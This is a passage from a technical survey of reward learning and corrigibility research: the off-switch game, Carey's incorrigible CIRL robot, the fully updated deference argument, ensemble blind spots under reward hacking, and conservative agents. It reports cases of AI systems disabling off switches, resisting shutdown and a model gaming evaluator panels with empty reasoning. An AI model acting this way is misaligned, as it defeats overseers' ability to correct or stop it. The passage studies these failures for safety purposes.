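The median regret was zero in every class, so the error often left the robot's plan no worse. The figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns one class into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is exactly zero if the person would choose the same route from either list and each list is equally likely to be the person's. Individual A1 and A2 trials still gained or lost about half a point.

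B3 is the dangerous class because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose a person who dislikes lava has only two routes, which cross five and six lava cells, and takes the five-cell route. If the robot's list wrongly shows alternatives that cross one and two cells, the person will appear to seek out lava. With β = 1, equal prior probabilities, and candidate rewards of +1 and −1 per lava cell, the robot would assign a 99 per cent probability to the person liking lava. With the correct list, it would assign a 73 per cent probability to the person disliking it.

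A single trial with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the B3 average. Freedman and colleagues drew the lists at random, so the results don't show how common each class is among real people. They did test one realistic bias, in which a person assumes that a route has to end at the "goal". The best route avoided lava and ended elsewhere, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot became less certain than it should have been and still chose a worse plan, with a regret of 0.67.

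They suggest erring on the side of a long list, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. A2 is also better for a cautious planner because it leaves the robot underconfident, whereas A1 makes it overconfident even when the average regret is negligible. However, the simulated robots maximised reward under the posterior mean, so the experiment does not show how much a risk-averse planner would have gained.

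### How much do small errors matter?

No model of people will ever be exactly right, so reward learning needs small modelling errors to have small effects. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that this can fail when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a way of behaving that is arbitrarily close to the model but leads to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof changes the probabilities of only the demonstrated actions. These are isolated points among infinitely many actions, so the overall behaviour hardly changes, but the learner infers the reward from those points alone.

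Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived, and prove a reassuring result for smoother behaviour. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters, with a constant c that measures how sharply it curves. Roughly, if raising a reward turns someone away from an action, raising it further must not bring them back. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

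The divergence compares the person's real behaviour with the assumed behaviour in the situations the person encounters. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. Improving the model of the person reduces the divergence and lowers the limit on the squared error in proportion.

This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that even a slight error in the discount rate can leave the learned reward no better than an arbitrary one. Hong and colleagues avoid those cases by assuming that the data single out one true reward, which excludes pairs of rewards that lead to the same behaviour. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.95 and 0.96, Hong and colleagues' limit for errors in the discount rate allows a divergence of up to 50, which is too high to be useful.

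Their experiments were more encouraging than the formula. In three gridworlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or were too short-sighted. In the video game Lunar Lander, they misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. Small errors in the learner's model of these people consistently led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these players and treated it as the true model of their behaviour. As the learner's model moved from near-perfect play towards that network, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

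Each test had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the correct reward was always among the candidates. The learner also kept only a single best estimate, so the tests can't show whether a posterior would have been overconfident. Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward itself because some new environments can turn a small disagreement between rewards into a large loss, and there is no general limit on that loss. Such an environment might appear at deployment.

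### The off-switch game

If a learner can be confidently wrong about people, its designers will want it to accept correction. Uncertainty about the reward is supposed to help here too. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a distribution over it. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or press the off switch.

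A rational person allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], and the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The shortcut from the earlier planning example, worth +12, +9 or −6 with equal probability, gives these values:

| Robot's choice | If U = 12 | If U = 9 | If U = −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 12 | 9 | −6 | 5 |
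| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 12 | 9 | 0 | 7 |

The robot gains 2 points by waiting because the person's decision, like Alice's answer about lava, gives it information about U. If lightning were as likely as the person to turn the robot off, the robot would not have this reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

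People make mistakes, and the robot has to weigh these against its own uncertainty. If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, waiting for them is worth 7 − 9e, so the robot still waits as long as e is below 22 per cent. If the probability of the −6 candidate falls to 1 per cent and the other two share the rest equally, the robot will act without waiting for anyone who errs more than about once in 174 decisions. This is sensible if the robot is right to be so sure. The paper's example is a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot whose confidence is misplaced makes the same calculation, so it can bypass a competent adult too.

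Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

Later versions of the game add conditions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, and proves that the AI may have reason to disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, a person who can't see that the lava has cooled might stop a robot that can. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will shut down when it should, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the agent knows everything the person observes and that the person never asks for an unnecessary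 shutdown. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the robot learn the person's preferences from their behaviour, and repeats the warning that a robot too certain of what an irrational person wants has less incentive to defer.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies where that uncertainty comes from, using a robot that learns from a person's orders and may refuse them. Milli et al. prove that if the robot's model is correct and the person sometimes errs, the best policy earns more reward than blind obedience. As the robot learns, it refuses more of the mistaken orders, until it follows only the best ones.

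In the next simulations, the robot had the wrong list of features. The true reward depended on ten features. A robot missing some of them obeyed less than it should have, and could earn less than a robot that followed every order. A robot with unnecessary extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but still eventually earned as much as possible.

An order that depends on a missing feature looks like a mistake to the robot. For example, if three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), any weights that favour the third action over the second also favour the second over the first, and vice versa, so the middle action is never the single best. If the person orders it for a reason the robot cannot represent, such as lava on either side, the robot will overrule them every time. Adding features gives the robot more ways to explain an order, which is why the superfluous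 ones made it more obedient.

Using a full posterior had a drawback. An error about the person's reliability could mislead a Bayesian robot, because the assumed reliability determines how far the person's orders outweigh the prior. As in the Boltzmann model earlier, the same error made no difference to a robot that used only the best-fitting reward. Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period to detect missing features, and they recommend erring on the side of obedience until robots have better models.

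A wrong hypothesis class can remove a robot's incentive to accept shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example involving a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal name for an assistance game.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows the value of θ. One robot in ten has been programmed with a plus sign instead of the minus, so it calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54.

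The faulty robot is properly uncertain about θ and updates correctly on everything the person tells it. But it rates the risky action above the safe one for both values of θ, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. Adding an off switch changes nothing, because shutting down scores 0 and the robot expects continuing to score at least 2 under either hypothesis. In the off-switch formula, Δ falls to zero when no candidate makes U negative, and any chance of a mistaken shutdown then makes waiting worse than acting. Risk-averse planning would not help either, since the worst outcome the robot considers possible scores 2. One robot in twenty has both the fault and θ = 1, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than all the other cases can add.

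Carey's figures are invented, and testing might catch an error this crude. But the example shows that the protection described in the earlier theorems depends on the robot's posterior being correct, while an off switch is meant for cases where something is wrong. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system. In the example, forcing the robot to obey shutdown orders raises the best achievable average to 0.9 points. This works only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the switch operates, and the faulty robot did avoid them when Carey gave it a way to do so.

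### Does deference fade as the robot learns?

The incentive to wait comes from uncertainty, so it should shrink as the robot learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, argues that a capable AI would not defer even while it was still learning.

In its example, an AI has ruled out one of three possible rewards because its programmers reached for the off switch when it began to pursue that one. The other two are equally probable. An outcome that is ideal under one of them scores 10 under that reward and 0 under the other, while the best compromise scores 5 under both. If people would achieve 7 under the correct reward after switching the AI off, shutting down is better than compromising. But the AI could score 10 by avoiding shutdown and studying people until it knows which reward is correct. An AI that foresees this has a reason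 to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help, according to Arbital. The AI deferred only because it expected people's behaviour to depend on the correct reward, so it can learn about that reward by watching them. If it can learn nothing more, it has no reason to defer and optimises the average of the remaining candidate rewards.

Resistance is harmful only if the AI's final answer is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour and will readily ask people about it, but all of its hypotheses include the paperclips. If its hypotheses had included what people really want and a correct account of how they show it, the AI would have learned that instead.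 Arbital accepts that there would then be little need for an off switch. The argument is therefore best understood as describing another consequence of misspecification. The AI stops deferring once it has resolved the uncertainty it can represent, but it is still wrong because none of its hypotheses was right.

Astral Codex Ten published several replies from Stuart Russell, a co-author of "The Off-Switch Game", with answers from Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell argued that a method for learning human values is progress even if it is imperfect, just as writing a square-root algorithm is progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that such a method would probably be much simpler than a full description of human values, but said this would not make an AI accept shutdown when the method is wrong. Russell also maintained that the AI would eventually let itself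 be switched off, for the reasons given in the paper.

Those reasons hold if the penalty for resisting is large enough. In the example, resisting earns the AI 10 points instead of 7. If every reward it considers plausible subtracts more than 3 points for disabling a switch against people's will, it shuts down. Most people would object strongly to being overruled, so a reasonable learner might well discover that penalty early. But the penalty would still have to exceed whatever the AI expects to gain by resisting, and that gain grows with its abilities.

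Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists this as a limit on the result, along with the need for calibrated uncertainty and for people whose interventions reliably reflect what they want. An engineer can try to limit the robot's other sources of information, but calibration is harder to guarantee when the hypothesis class is wrong.

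## Does disagreement between models reveal when all of them are wrong?

Developers who can't compute a posterior often train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The reward models that all favoured overlong summaries disagreed too little to give much warning. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains why by splitting each model's error into a part that all the models share and a part unique to that model.

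### Shared and individual error

Suppose three reward models score an answer whose true quality is 1.0. All three learned the same bias from the same human judgements, which adds 0.8 to each score. Each model also has an individual error, of +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, so the scores are 2.1, 1.7 and 1.6. Averaging the scores cancels the individual errors but leaves the whole shared error, giving 1.8. The scores differ only because of the individual errors, so their spread would be the same if the shared error were 0 or 8.

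Let S be the variance of the shared error, I the variance of each individual error and J the number of models. If these errors are independent of each other, then

variance of the average score's error = S + I / J

expected disagreement = I × (J − 1) / J

Disagreement here means the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Suppose two ensembles each contain five models, and each model on its own has an error variance of 1. In the first ensemble, S is 0.6 and I is 0.4, so the average score has an error variance of 0.68 and the disagreement is 0.32. In the second, S is 0.1 and I is 0.9, so the average score has an error variance of 0.28 and the disagreement is 0.72. The second ensemble is much more accurate although its members disagree more than twice as much, so a developer who chose the ensemble with less disagreement would get the less accurate one.

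### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

More careful analysis of the scores would not help, because the same scores fit many different shared errors. The proof takes four steps:

1. Write the score that model j gives to answer a as q(a) + eⱼ(a), where q is the true quality and eⱼ is the model's error.
2. Choose any function h(a).
3. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error.
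4. The scores are unchanged, because (q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ.

The scores 2.1, 1.7 and 1.6 therefore fit an answer of quality 1.0 that all three models overrate by 0.8, and they fit an answer of quality 1.8 with no shared error just as well. The mean, the lowest score and the disagreement are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the scores can tell them apart. Adding models doesn't help, because step 3 applies to the new ones too. (Afrin and Shihab require h to average zero over the possible answers to a prompt. A constant would raise or lower every answer equally and could not change which one wins.)

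Only evidence from outside the ensemble, or an assumption about what shared errors look like, can establish whether all the models are wrong. The proof doesn't rule out that disagreement is useful in practice. If unfamiliar inputs tend to increase both shared errors and errors that differ between models, then high disagreement is a sign that shared error is likely too. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks behave this way.

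### How many models is an ensemble worth?

If r is the average correlation between the models' errors, J models reduce the variance of the error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1) r)

independent models would. Five models with r = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Ten count as about 1.6, and no number of them exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

Using models from different companies may not lower r by much. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 analysis by Guneet Kohli in which the votes of nine leading language models from seven families, used as judges, were worth about two independent votes. They also cite a comparison of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors.

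The correlation also doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently. All three could be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. Both cases have r = 0, but the difference matters a great deal for a system that acts on unanimous approval.

### What a longer search finds

A shared error does more harm when a system searches for high scores, because the search favours candidates that the models overrate. Let v be the error variance of the average score. If large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with that variance, then picking the best of K candidates overstates the winner's quality, on average, by at most

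√(2 v ln K)

The expected loss relative to the best available candidate is at most twice this amount. The winner has the highest score, so it can beat a better candidate only if its error is larger, and the loss is at most the difference between the two errors.

This limit keeps growing slowly as candidates are added. For the five models with r = 0.6, v is 0.68, and the limit is 2.2 with 32 candidates and 3.1 with 1,024. A single model has a limit of 2.6 with 32 candidates. The five models reach that limit at about 163 candidates. An unlimited number of such models would reach it at about 322, so adding models can offset only about a tenfold increase in the number of candidates.

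The formula gives an upper bound on overstatement. The actual overstatement can be much lower, but if the errors are normally distributed and independent between candidates, the largest error does grow at this rate. The result also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given everything the search has found so far. Afrin and Shihab point out that repeated training can break this condition by moving a model towards answers on which the scores are wrong.

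### Tests with real reward models

In one test, Afrin and Shihab used up to four reward models from three families to pick the best of 32 answers written by one of two small language models. Another reward model stood in for true quality. The four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Compared with a single reward model, using all four reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best candidate fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Some of the improvement may have come from which reward models were added rather than how many.

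The figure of 1.5 may also be too low. If the model that stands in for true quality overrates an answer, every other model appears to underrate it by the same amount, which looks exactly like a shared error. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, a noisy stand-in raised the estimate to 1.63. The choice of stand-in also matters in practice. Two reward models from different families agreed moderately on mathematics answers, with a rank correlation of 0.42, but their correlation on open-ended prompts was −0.21.

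Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because a program can check the answers. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and 44 of the problems got at least one correct answer. Averaging the scores of five reward models picked a correct answer for 12 problems. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement, and weighting the models by their error correlations each did so for 13. The best single model, chosen in advance on other problems, did so for 9. None of these alternatives was reliably different from the plain average. The ensemble of five chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than single models in general, with a margin of 0.3 to 5.8 points.

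Their attempt to give a guarantee for real tasks failed for lack of data. With 80 pairs of answers to estimate v, the limits were as wide as the whole range of possible scores in all 855 settings. Useful limits would have required about 100,000 pairs.

Disagreement has also been a poor guide to which data to collect. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving (2022) found the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and that asking people about the most disputed answers worked no better than asking about random ones. Afrin and Shihab compared the same two strategies in a pilot with three pairs of training runs. The disputed prompts did slightly better each time, but three pairs are too few to rule out chance.

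### A robot with a faulty verifier

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (November 2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues put known errors into the system that scores a robot's options. They used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier, made up of a physics simulator and a scoring rule, predicted the next five steps of each sequence and scored them, giving equal weight to safety and progress. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence, then chose again.

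The robot was also simulated, so the researchers could keep its world accurate while adding errors to the verifier. They either added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to the predicted positions of objects, or made the verifier's simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The 60 task cases involved grasping objects correctly and keeping clear of obstacles and human hands. The robot attempted each case ten times per condition. The table shows how often it finished the task without breaking a safety rule, and how often it broke one. Every row except the first uses 75 candidates. As with language models, soft selection picks at random but favours high scores. The table gives its results at the best setting for each error.

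| Verifier | Safe completion | Violations | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one candidate) | 43.8% | 10.3% | – | – |
| Perfect | 49.8% | 4.5% | – | – |
| Position noise | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |

With the faulty verifiers, using 75 candidates was on average no worse than using one, but most of the safety benefit disappeared. Averaged over the three errors, the violation rate fell from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent, whereas a perfect verifier more than halved it.

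Some tasks went badly. With position noise, safe completion of a task that involved handing over a soda can fell from 50 to 10 per cent as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75. When the robot had to put down a frying pan, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.12 to 0.20 while their accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never finished that task safely, although it always did with 75 candidates and a perfect verifier. In the hardest tasks around people, when the verifier's simulation made the arm too strong, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 per cent and violations rose from 10 to 18 per cent as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

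In the 40 easier cases, the researchers then counted the unsafe choices that the verifier had predicted to be safe. For position noise, they applied a stricter rule to saved decisions, discarding every candidate with a predicted violation and choosing the remaining one with the most progress. Under this rule, the missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. In separate runs under the original rule, they also rose as the number of candidates increased, from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. No filter based on the verifier's own predictions could have removed these choices, because the verifier predicted no violation for any of them.

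Part of the rise under position noise may come from a difference in which decisions were counted. With 5 candidates, the verifier predicted a violation for all of them at 268 decisions, and the researchers left those decisions out. With 75 candidates, at least one always looked safe, so the count included these presumably more dangerous moments. The counts for the two arm errors don't have this problem.

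Khattar and colleagues used one verifier at a time, but the verifiers' errors were of the two kinds an ensemble would face. The position noise is random, so a second verifier with its own noise would often disagree with the first, and averaging the two should help. An arm that responds too strongly causes a systematic error, so every verifier with the same simulator settings would classify the same unsafe movement as safe.

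Soft selection brought modest gains, and no single setting was best for every error. Surprisingly, for both arm errors it finished more tasks safely than the perfect verifier with ordinary selection, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The verifier's predictions were also perfect only for the next five steps, and a high score over five steps doesn't always lead to a finished task.

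The researchers also tried calibration, refitting the weights on safety and progress so that the chosen movements did better under the accurate score. In the hardest tasks around people, with the arm too strong, this reversed the decline, and safe completion rose from 80 to 86 per cent as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. Across all the held-out cases with that error, calibration raised safe completion only slightly, from 52.3 per cent with soft selection under the original weights to 53.9 per cent. With the arm too weak, it lowered safe completion from 54.2 to 48.8 per cent and raised violations from 3.2 to 5.1 per cent. Under position noise, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations also rose.

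### A panel of evaluators

Long training against a panel of language models shows the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on primary-school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. The reward for each solution was the log-probability that an evaluator model assigned to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, almost as fast as in training on the correct answers.

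When training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with repetitions of the final answer and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators, the model itself and three others from different developers. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had learned to produce empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

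The panel was already fairly cautious because, as in the driving test, averaging logarithms gives extra weight to the least favourable judgement. It took evidence from outside the panel to limit the decline in accuracy, which was only slight when an evaluator saw the correct answer for just 1 per cent of the prompts.

### Do networks become uncertain on unfamiliar inputs?

Disagreement could still be a useful warning of shared error if it reliably rose on unfamiliar inputs, but the evidence that it does is mixed. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ensembles with several other ways of estimating a classifier's uncertainty. The tests used images with 80 combinations of distortion type and strength, text from new topics, and altered advertising data. Every method's uncertainty estimates became less reliable as the data moved further from the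 training set, and good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five models were enough to get most of the benefit.

Results on completely unfamiliar data depended on the task. Ensembles trained on photographs of objects made suitably uncertain predictions about pictures of house numbers, but most methods trained on handwritten digits made confident predictions about pictures of letters.

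Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) gave a more hopeful account in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Across eight datasets, they found that a network's predictions tended to move towards one constant as inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so the output depends mostly on constants learned in training.

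A reward predictor that falls back on average rewards when inputs are unfamiliar can produce caution without any measure of uncertainty. In one test, naming one of ten kinds of object earned 1 point if correct and lost 4 if wrong, while abstaining scored 0. The average reward for naming any one kind is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a predictor that falls back on averages will abstain. The trained network did abstain more often as the pictures became less familiar. An ordinary classifier, which had no reason to abstain in training, almost never did.

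Whether the constant is cautious depends on the training data. Suppose Alice's training map is 70 per cent dirt, worth 0.1, and 30 per cent grass, worth −0.2. The average is 0.01, so a network that falls back on it will predict a higher reward for lava than for grass. Several networks trained on the same map would fall back on the same average. Their predictions for lava would then agree because the map contained no lava, and an uncertainty penalty would subtract almost nothing.

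The pattern also has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered inputs to fool a digit classifier, its predictions moved away from the constant. This is worrying for reward models, because optimisation also searches for inputs that produce extreme outputs. A network that estimated ages from faces gave higher ages when speckled noise covered the picture, perhaps because the noise resembled wrinkles. The digit task in *Learning to Be Cautious* seems to be another exception. An agent that fell back on averages would have asked for help, because asking was worth more than a blind guess, but the agent with a single network hardly ever did so when shown the clothing pictures.

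Later work has narrowed down where the pattern should appear. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) suggests a partial explanation from the theory of very wide networks. When inputs have many dimensions, such a network can give almost the same output across a region that includes many unfamiliar inputs. Normalisation layers keep a network's internal signals within limits. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that networks with unbounded outputs and no such layers instead produce increasingly extreme values. It describes a constant output as more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than an absurd one.

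The size of the disagreement is also hard to interpret. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement shrinks as networks get wider, even when their accuracy stays the same. Kirsch suggests that a wide network already averages over many internal parts, much as an ensemble does, so the averages of separately trained networks are similar. In a test with digits and clothing, wider networks disagreed less on both, but their disagreement separated the two slightly better. A developer could therefore still use disagreement to rank inputs by unfamiliarity, but a penalty with a fixed weight would weaken as models get larger.

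Young proves that when the training data don't determine a prediction, an ensemble's disagreement can reflect only the models' random starting weights. In the case he analyses, doubling the scale of those weights doubles the spread of the predictions, even though the data are the same.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that no adjustment of this kind will be enough. A classifier's uncertainty concerns which of the known labels fits best, so a classifier that knows only cats and dogs can confidently label an aeroplane a cat. Measuring how far an input lies from familiar ones inside the network has a similar weakness. After training on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, one network represented dogs so much like cats that a distance measure could barely tell unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, scoring 0.54 where guessing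 scores 0.5. Training had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network had not learned them. Li and colleagues conclude that ensembles and larger models do not solve this problem, because their training does not require the missing features either.

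## What can protect a system whose hypotheses are all wrong?

Training more models on the same data doesn't help if all of them lack the same feature. Protection then has to come from outside the models, or from a hypothesis class wide enough to contain the truth.

### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

The data often contain evidence that a hypothesis class is wrong. In the earlier example, one hypothesis predicted about 350 choices of route A when the person made about 300. It was plainly wrong, but Bayes' rule only compared it with a worse one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that looks for such evidence by inferring the person's reliability, β, together with the reward. If the person's behaviour looks nearly random under every candidate reward,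 the posterior shifts to low values of β. At β = 0 all rewards predict the same random behaviour, so the data favour none of them and the robot keeps its prior over rewards.

The researchers also applied this to people who push a robot arm while it works. Suppose the robot knows only one feature, the height of a cup above the table. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down. Someone who wants the cup upright twists it, which changes its height by accident, and an ordinary learner would draw a false conclusion about height. The robot therefore compares each push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

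β = k / (2λ × (‖push‖² − ‖gentlest push‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. A push that wastes a lot of effort gives a low β. From earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, the robot learns which values of β are typical when its features explain a push and which are typical when they don't. This helps it estimate the probability p that they explain the new push. Its update rule is

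new weights = old weights − α × p × (features after the push − features before)

The weights are costs, and α is the size of a full step. With p = 1 this is the ordinary learning rule, and with p = 0 the robot learns nothing. If α is 0.1 and the push lowers the feature by 2, the weight rises by 0.18 when p = 0.9 but by only 0.01 when p = 0.05.

In one test, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. When they tried to keep the cup away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot confident of the right reward. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which it had no feature for, the robot gave every candidate a low β. In a later study, 12 participants corrected the arm by hand. The check significantly reduced the robot's errors when the corrections concerned an unknown feature, and made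 no significant difference when the feature was known. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but did not rate the robot significantly better at doing the task as they wanted. This makes sense because ignoring a correction does not teach the robot what the person meant.

The check misses an error when a wrong reward happens to fit. When Bobu and colleagues had the people themselves start in a different position, some who were protecting their clothes also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The check can also raise false alarms. Most people who were asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula rated lowering it at once as better, so single demonstrations looked unreliable.

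The check also gets weaker as the hypothesis class grows. A large neural network can represent some reward that explains almost any single demonstration, so the robot needs many varied demonstrations before no reward in the class fits them all. Even then, the robot can't tell from low confidence whether the candidate rewards or the Boltzmann model is wrong. And no test of fit can expose an error about an option that nobody has had the chance to take. Route C in the earlier example was such an option, and both hypotheses valued it at +5 when it was worth −100.

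### Learning more slowly

An engineer who expects the hypotheses to be wrong can let the data count for less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(r | D) ∝ P(D | r)^η × P(r)

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. SafeBayes, which Grünwald and van Ommen proposed for their regression where Bayes' rule performed badly, chooses η from the data. For each η, it goes through the observations in order and scores how well individual hypotheses drawn from the current posterior predict the next observation. It scores hypotheses individually because a mixture of poor models predicted well in that regression.

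Tempering by a fixed amount delays false certainty but doesn't prevent it. Ordinary Bayes gave odds of about 83,000 to 1 after 500 choices between A and B. With η = 0.1, the odds are only about 3 to 1 after 500 choices, but they reach 83,000 to 1 after 5,000. In the version where the losing hypothesis correctly valued C at −100, the average value of C is about −21 after 500 choices with η = 0.1, so even an ordinary planner refuses it. The average rises above zero after about 1,300 choices, compared with about 130 under ordinary Bayes.

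A floor under each hypothesis's probability does not wear off. If the losing hypothesis always keeps at least 5 per cent, the average value of C can't rise above 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25. A floor of 1 per cent would not be enough for an ordinary planner, since the average could then reach 3.95. It would help a 1-of-20 planner somewhat, because 18 per cent of its samples of 20 hypotheses would include the one that is right about C.

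The drawback is that the system never converges on one hypothesis. If C is worth 5, the planner with the 5 per cent floor forgoes it on every trip, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of trips. A 5 per cent floor also allows at most 20 hypotheses. Neither a floor nor tempering can add a hypothesis that the system lacked from the start.

### A pessimist with a very wide class

The opposite approach is to include almost every possible hypothesis. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose hypotheses are world models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. The class can include every world model that a computer could run. At each step, the agent takes the most probable models until together they hold a set fraction of the posterior probability, such as 95 per cent, and chooses the policy with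 the best worst case among them. It can also defer to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that engineers already trust. It tends to defer when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the agent's own worst case, and always defers when that worst case is zero, the lowest possible reward.

Their main safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. Let E be any event that a program can recognise within the computing limits set for the class. With probability at least

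1 − (1 − f) / (c × w)

the agent never, in its whole lifetime, takes an action that makes E happen for the first time. If E ever happens, the mentor's action brought it about. Here w is the prior probability of the true world model. The number c compares it with an altered model, which matches the truth until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever.

The proof depends on this altered model. Until E happens, it makes the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence before then can lower its probability relative to the true model's. If f is close enough to 1, the altered model stays among those the agent plans against, and any plan that immediately causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses a better plan or calls the mentor. The theorem about imitators in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* relied on a similar construction, a program that behaves normally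 until some new event, but in that setting the construction created a danger.

Nobody has to describe the catastrophe or know what it is, but the required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, f must be within one part in 100 billion of 1 to keep the risk below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true model starts with a high probability. If this raises w to 0.5, an f of 0.999995 is enough.

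The theorem still assumes that the true world model is in the class. This assumption is mild if the class contains all computable models, but nobody can run an agent that uses that class. A small class makes the agent practical but the assumption doubtful. The guarantee also covers only actions that cause E immediately. Causing E a year later counts as a different event, which may be too complex for the class.

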